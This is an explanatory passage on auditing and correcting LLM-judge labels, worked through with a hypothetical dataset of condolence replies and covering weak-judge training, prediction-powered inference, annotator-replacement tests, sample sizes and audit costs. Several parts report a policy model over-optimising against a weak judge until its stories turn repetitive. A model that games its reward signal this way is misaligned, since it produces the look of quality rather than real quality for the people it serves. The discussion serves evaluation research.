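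independent ones. With 32 judges and a correlation of .5, that is 32 / 16.5, or about two. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites earlier work in which correlated errors shrank a panel of models to a small number of effective votes.

### Making expert judgements go further

Expert scores for reinforcement learning would cost far more than labels for a fixed dataset. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, looked for ways to use fewer expert scores. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories on 500 suggested topics. The "expert" was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a detailed critique of a story and then scored it from 0 to 100.

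They first trained the small model directly on the expert's scores. This raised its stories by 39 points and took roughly 150,000 scored stories. They treated those 39 points as the whole of the possible gain and measured cheaper methods by the share they recovered:

share recovered = (score with the cheaper method − starting score) / 39

In the cheapest method, Qwen3-8B graded its own stories using the expert's instructions. This recovered 8% of the gain, or about 3 points, before the model began to over-optimise. Even this figure overstates the method's performance, because the researchers used the expert's scores to choose the best stopping point.

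Their next method improved the weak judge's rubric. Opus read ten stories along with its own critiques and the weak judge's, then wrote a rubric meant to bring the weak judge's grades closer to its own. The researchers generated 20 such rubrics, tested them on 800 stories with expert scores, and averaged the grades from the best three. During training, they sent 100 new stories to the expert every 50 steps. When the expert's scores clearly fell, they stopped and wrote new rubrics.

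After four rounds, this recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than direct training. Most of the improvement came by the end of the first revision. Writing a rubric took only ten critiques. Most of the expert samples were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation, so a developer who budgets only for writing the rubric would greatly underestimate the number of samples needed.

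Fine-tuning the weak judge worked much better. The researchers trained it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. Then, every few hundred steps, they collected critiques of newer stories and trained it again. The costs in the table are based on $7.50 per expert sample, the amount Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid for one comparison.

| Judge that scores the stories | Share of gain recovered | Expert samples | Cost at $7.50 each |
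|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 100% by definition | about 150,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Weak judge with revised rubrics | up to 35% | about 3,000 | $22,500 |
| Weak judge trained on a small set of critiques | about 80% | about 7,500 | $56,250 |
| Weak judge trained on a large set of critiques | 100% | about 50,000 | $375,000 |

The written critiques were worth paying for. When the judge was given only the scores from the large set, training over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. When it was given only the critiques, it did as well as with both. For the condolence replies, this suggests asking readers why a reply sounds hollow as well as whether it does. Sending the expert the stories on which the weak judge was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, was no better than picking stories at random.

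The researchers repeated the work with a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for research experiments, while Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. The weak judge recovered 39% of the gain without help, and revised rubrics did no better. Fine-tuning recovered the full gain with a tenth as many expert samples. Rubrics may therefore help mainly when the judge is already poor.

These results are hard to apply to people because Opus stood in for the expert. Opus is a single judge with consistent taste, and its scores for the same story varied by only 4 or 5 points. Its instructions also specified some of that taste, including a dislike of clichés and overt philosophising. A panel of bereaved readers would disagree far more, so a weak judge would need more critiques to learn their shared preferences, and they may not share enough for it to learn.

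A language model may also find another language model's taste unusually easy to copy, since both learned from much of the same text. The 39 points come from Opus's judgements. No human readers compared the stories, and earlier AI judges have given AI-written fiction near-perfect marks that people didn't agree with. Direct training eventually made the stories repetitive, so the researchers stopped it by hand, which makes the ceiling partly a matter of judgement.

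The dollar figures probably also understate the method's cost. A model can write 7,500 long critiques in an afternoon, but a person paid $7.50 to choose between two excerpts would reasonably want more to write an essay on each story. Ye and Benton acknowledge that the stand-in is a simplification, and they ran each method only once or twice.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

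A developer who only needs an average, such as the share of condolence replies that readers would call warm, can combine the judge's labels with human labels without training anything. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is on average.

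Let f(x) be the judge's label for a reply and y the readers' label, with 1 for warm and 0 for not warm. If people label n replies and the other N have only the judge's label, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ f(x) over the N replies − (1/n) · Σ (f(x) − y) over the n replies

Suppose bereaved readers label 500 of the 10,000 replies. The judge labels 400 of them warm (80%) and the readers label 325 warm (65%), so the judge's rate is 15 points too high. The judge labels 78% of the other 9,500 replies warm, and subtracting 15 points gives an estimate of 63%.

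The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √( variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N )

The first term matters most, because n is small. Suppose that, among the 500 replies with human labels, the judge called 90 warm that readers found cold, and 15 cold that readers found warm. The variance of f − y is then .21 − .15² = .1875, and the margin is 3.9 points. With the human labels alone, the margin would be 4.2 points. Adding 9,500 model labels narrows it by only 0.3 points, because this judge disagrees with readers on 21% of replies. If it disagreed on only 6%, the margin would shrink to about 2.3 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 1,600 of them.

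With a bad enough judge, the combined estimate can be worse than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight λ that the data determine:

readers' average on the sample + λ · (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample)

At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it does not use the judge. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6. The estimate becomes .65 + .6 × (.78 − .80) = 63.8%, with a margin of 3.6 points, the same as about 680 human labels would give. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that limits such savings to at most half the human labels when the judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates.

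The method works only if the 500 replies are a random sample from the same collection. The developer also can't have used them to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge will then look more accurate on those replies than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

A more basic limitation for training data is that the formula corrects the average but not the individual labels. Readers found 90 of the 400 replies the judge had labelled "warm" to be cold, so about 1,700 of the other 7,410 it labelled warm are probably cold too, but the formula doesn't show which ones.

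Researchers sometimes combine human and model scores without using the human scores to correct the model scores. In *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested funny captions on 1,000 images. People scored the captions for a fixed 20% of the images, a model judge scored the rest, and the researchers averaged all the scores. If the judge overrates a model's captions by b points, that average is too high by 0.8 · b.

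That matters because the reported gain is small. With a Western cultural setting, training raised the model's overall score from 6.43 to 6.63 out of 10. If the judge overrated the trained captions by a quarter of a point, that alone could account for the 0.20 gain. Such bias is plausible because a model judge had also ranked captions during training. In a separate check, three candidate judges agreed with the expected choice less often when two captions were close in quality. If the judge had also scored the 200 images that people scored, the researchers could have measured its bias and subtracted it, using a few hundred more model calls.

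### May a model replace an annotator?

Sometimes the developer wants a yes-or-no decision about using the judge at all. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test. It needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 texts, and works like this:

1. Set one person aside and treat the others' labels as the reference.
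2. For each text, see whether the model or the person set aside matches the reference better. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the person, after allowing it a handicap ε because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three bereaved readers label 100 condolence replies. With the first reader set aside, she and the model tie on 75 replies, she does better on 15 and the model does better on 10. She leads by 5 points. The test statistic is

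t = (.05 − ε) / (.5 / √100)

where .5 is the standard deviation of the differences. Calderon and his co-authors suggest an ε of .2 when the people are experts, which gives t = −3 and a clear win for the model. With the .1 they suggest for crowd workers, t is −1 and the model doesn't win. The data are the same in both cases. The larger handicap for experts reflects their cost, but it also means that a model can officially replace an expert who labels noticeably better than it does. A developer should choose ε before seeing the results and report it.

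On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some form of prompt. But the detailed results were weaker. One dataset covered emotional support for queer young people, with ten aspects of each reply to judge. Every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. The models tended to fail on aspects that involved emotional intelligence or an understanding of the person's situation, which a judge of condolences also needs.

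The test requires the same people to label every text, which is awkward when 40 raters share the work. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their version draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether the panel's agreement falls. It repeats this on many random resamples of the texts. The fall in Krippendorff's alpha must be smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement:

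margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If bereaved readers have an alpha of .30, the margin is .07, so the alpha of the panel that includes the model must stay reliably above .23.

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, or 35%. The share rose to 47% when each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods. The higher figure is slightly inflated because trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

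The dataset mattered more than the model. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, although people agreed on it almost perfectly, with an alpha of .90. Putting a model on the panel lowered alpha to between .18 and .61. On a dataset about persuasion, it lowered alpha from .31 to .18 or less.

About 100 texts are usually enough for this test, but it is unreliable when people barely agree on the labels. When human alpha was below .1, even a model that answered at random began to pass, so the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least .2. The three people who judged HumorGen's jokes would fall below that threshold, since their agreement beyond chance was about .09. The test also can't detect a mistake that the model shares with its raters. For example, the model will pass easily if both mistake the usual empathic template for warmth.

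### Before anyone labels the sample

Passing such a test would show that the judge can stand in for a typical rater. An audit measures how good the labels in a particular dataset are and identifies where they are wrong. Suppose the developer has bought 10,000 condolence pairs with labels from a model judge.

The first step is to write down the quality and the readers in a sentence that a stranger could apply. "Which reply would feel warmer to an adult who lost a parent or partner in the past two years, and who knows that an AI wrote it?" is specific enough to recruit for, unlike "Which is warmer?" The developer should also decide in advance what result would count as a failure, because nearly any number looks acceptable once people have invested in the dataset. For example, the dataset could fail if its labels match a bereaved reader less often than a second bereaved reader does.

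The next step is a pilot in which three such readers each judge 100 pairs, at a cost of $2,250. If their alpha is below .2, the developer should rework the question or the instructions before paying for more judgements. The developer can also use the pilot to learn how long each pair takes to judge and whether the work upsets people, which matters more here than in most labelling projects.

The main sample has to be random, because the first 1,000 pairs may all come from one source, and pairs flagged as doubtful will make the dataset look worse than it is. Readers should not see the existing label, the judge's reasons or the name of the model that wrote each reply, since these could sway them. The developer should also randomize the order of the replies in each pair, and keep these pairs away from anyone still adjusting the judge's prompt.

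### How many pairs?

For a 95% margin of error e, the number of pairs is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the share of labels that match the readers' majority. Nobody knows p yet, so the safe choice is .5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 3 percentage points,

n = 3.84 × .25 / .0009 ≈ 1,067

and at $22.50 a pair the sample costs about $24,000.

| Margin of error | Pairs | Cost at $22.50 each |
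|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | $2,200 |
| 5 points | 384 | $8,600 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | $24,000 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | $54,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pairs. Because 1,067 is a sizeable fraction of a 10,000-pair collection, the standard finite-population correction lowers the number needed to about 964, which saves $2,300. For a collection of a million pairs, the number would stay at about 1,067, so auditing a large dataset costs hardly more than auditing a small one.

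The developer could instead spend the same $24,000 on one reader for each of 3,201 pairs, which reduces the margin to 1.7 points. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, it is better to spread labels over more items when the budget is large. A few hundred pairs should still go to three readers each, to measure agreement.

The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling, not errors from unsuitable or inattentive readers.

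### Where do the labels go wrong?

If the labels match the readers' majority on 80% of the 1,067 pairs, the margin of error is 2.4 points, so the figure for the whole dataset is probably between 78% and 82%. That might be acceptable if readers match each other about as often, but the average can hide parts of the dataset where the labels match less often.

Suppose 107 of the pairs include a religious reply, and the labels match readers on only 45% of these, compared with 84% of the other 960. Even with a margin of error of about 9 points for such a small group, agreement is far below the rest and no better than chance. It is also useful to divide the pairs by the kind of death, the length of the replies and the model that wrote them. With 20 subgroups, one will probably look unusual by chance, so the developer should confirm a surprising result on fresh pairs before acting on it.

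Results can also differ between subgroups of readers. Omar and colleagues tested models on a dataset of conversations rated for safety, and four passed against the raters as a whole. Only one, Gemma-3-12B, also passed against each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed against Latinx raters. A mostly Christian panel reviewing condolences might likewise approve labels that Muslim or non-religious readers would reject.

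A judge that flags replies as warm or not can make two kinds of error, and each needs its own rate. In the earlier sample of 500, the judge recognised 310 of the 325 replies that readers found warm, or 95%. But it also called 90 of the 175 cold replies warm, or 51%, and cold replies are the ones a filter needs to catch. The overall agreement of 79% doesn't show this weakness. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation pipelines treat a judge's output as the truth or apply fixes such as asking several times. Its method includes both error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between parts of the data.

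The developer can then run the bias tests for order, padding, templates and authorship. Several of these need only edited replies and more calls to the judge, so they can cover thousands of pairs for a few dollars. The tests help explain why part of the dataset is bad, for instance by showing that the judge picks any reply that mentions heaven.

### Correct the labels or replace them?

If the judge makes a consistent mistake but still distinguishes good replies from bad ones, the developer can adjust its scores, and should use the human sample to check whether the adjustment works. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting a judge for length lowered its success rate at finding the best machine-written summaries from .52 to .43, because people did give longer summaries higher scores (a correlation of .79). The correction helped on a test where people's labels didn't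 favor length.

If a correction fitted on half of the audited condolence pairs doesn't raise agreement with readers on the other half, the original labels should stay.

The judge's labels on the religious pairs match readers no better than chance, so adjusting them won't help and people will have to relabel the pairs. The whole dataset should contain about 1,000 such pairs, of which 107 already have human labels. Labeling the remaining 900 or so would cost about $20,000. Dropping them would be free but would leave the model with no guidance on religious replies. The developer should record which labels came from people and which from the judge, so that anyone who later finds a fault in the judge can tell which labels it affected.

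### Fresh labels during training

An audit describes only the replies in the file when the sample was drawn, not those the model writes later in training.

Ye and Benton's experiments show why a judge also needs fine-tuning on critiques of the writer's newer stories. They used weak judges from different rounds of fine-tuning to each train a fresh copy of the story writer. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the untrained writer. After several hundred training steps, judges from later rounds agreed with the expert more than earlier ones did. Training with a judge from the second or third round recovered the whole gain, but training with the first-round judge, which had been fine-tuned only on critiques of the untrained writer's stories, did not.

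For the condolence model, the developer could pause training five times and show three bereaved readers 100 pairs of replies, each with one from the current model and one from the untrained model. Each check costs $2,250 and has a margin of about 10 points, so it will catch only a large decline. If readers prefer the current model's replies in 60% of pairs at the second check and 45% at the fourth, the drop is just larger than chance would usually produce. If the judge's score has kept rising between those checks, the developer should go back to the version from the second check and retrain the judge on the readers' new verdicts and reasons.

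| Step | Pairs that people judge | Cost at $22.50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 | $2,250 |
| Random sample | 1,067 | $24,000 |
| Relabelling the religious pairs | about 900 | $20,000 |
| Five checks during training | 500 | $11,250 |
| Total | about 2,570 | $57,500 |

This is about a quarter of the $225,000 it would cost to have experts label every pair. Running the pilot first also saves money. If three bereaved readers can't agree in the pilot, the developer has spent only $2,250 and can hold the other $55,000 until it has improved the question.
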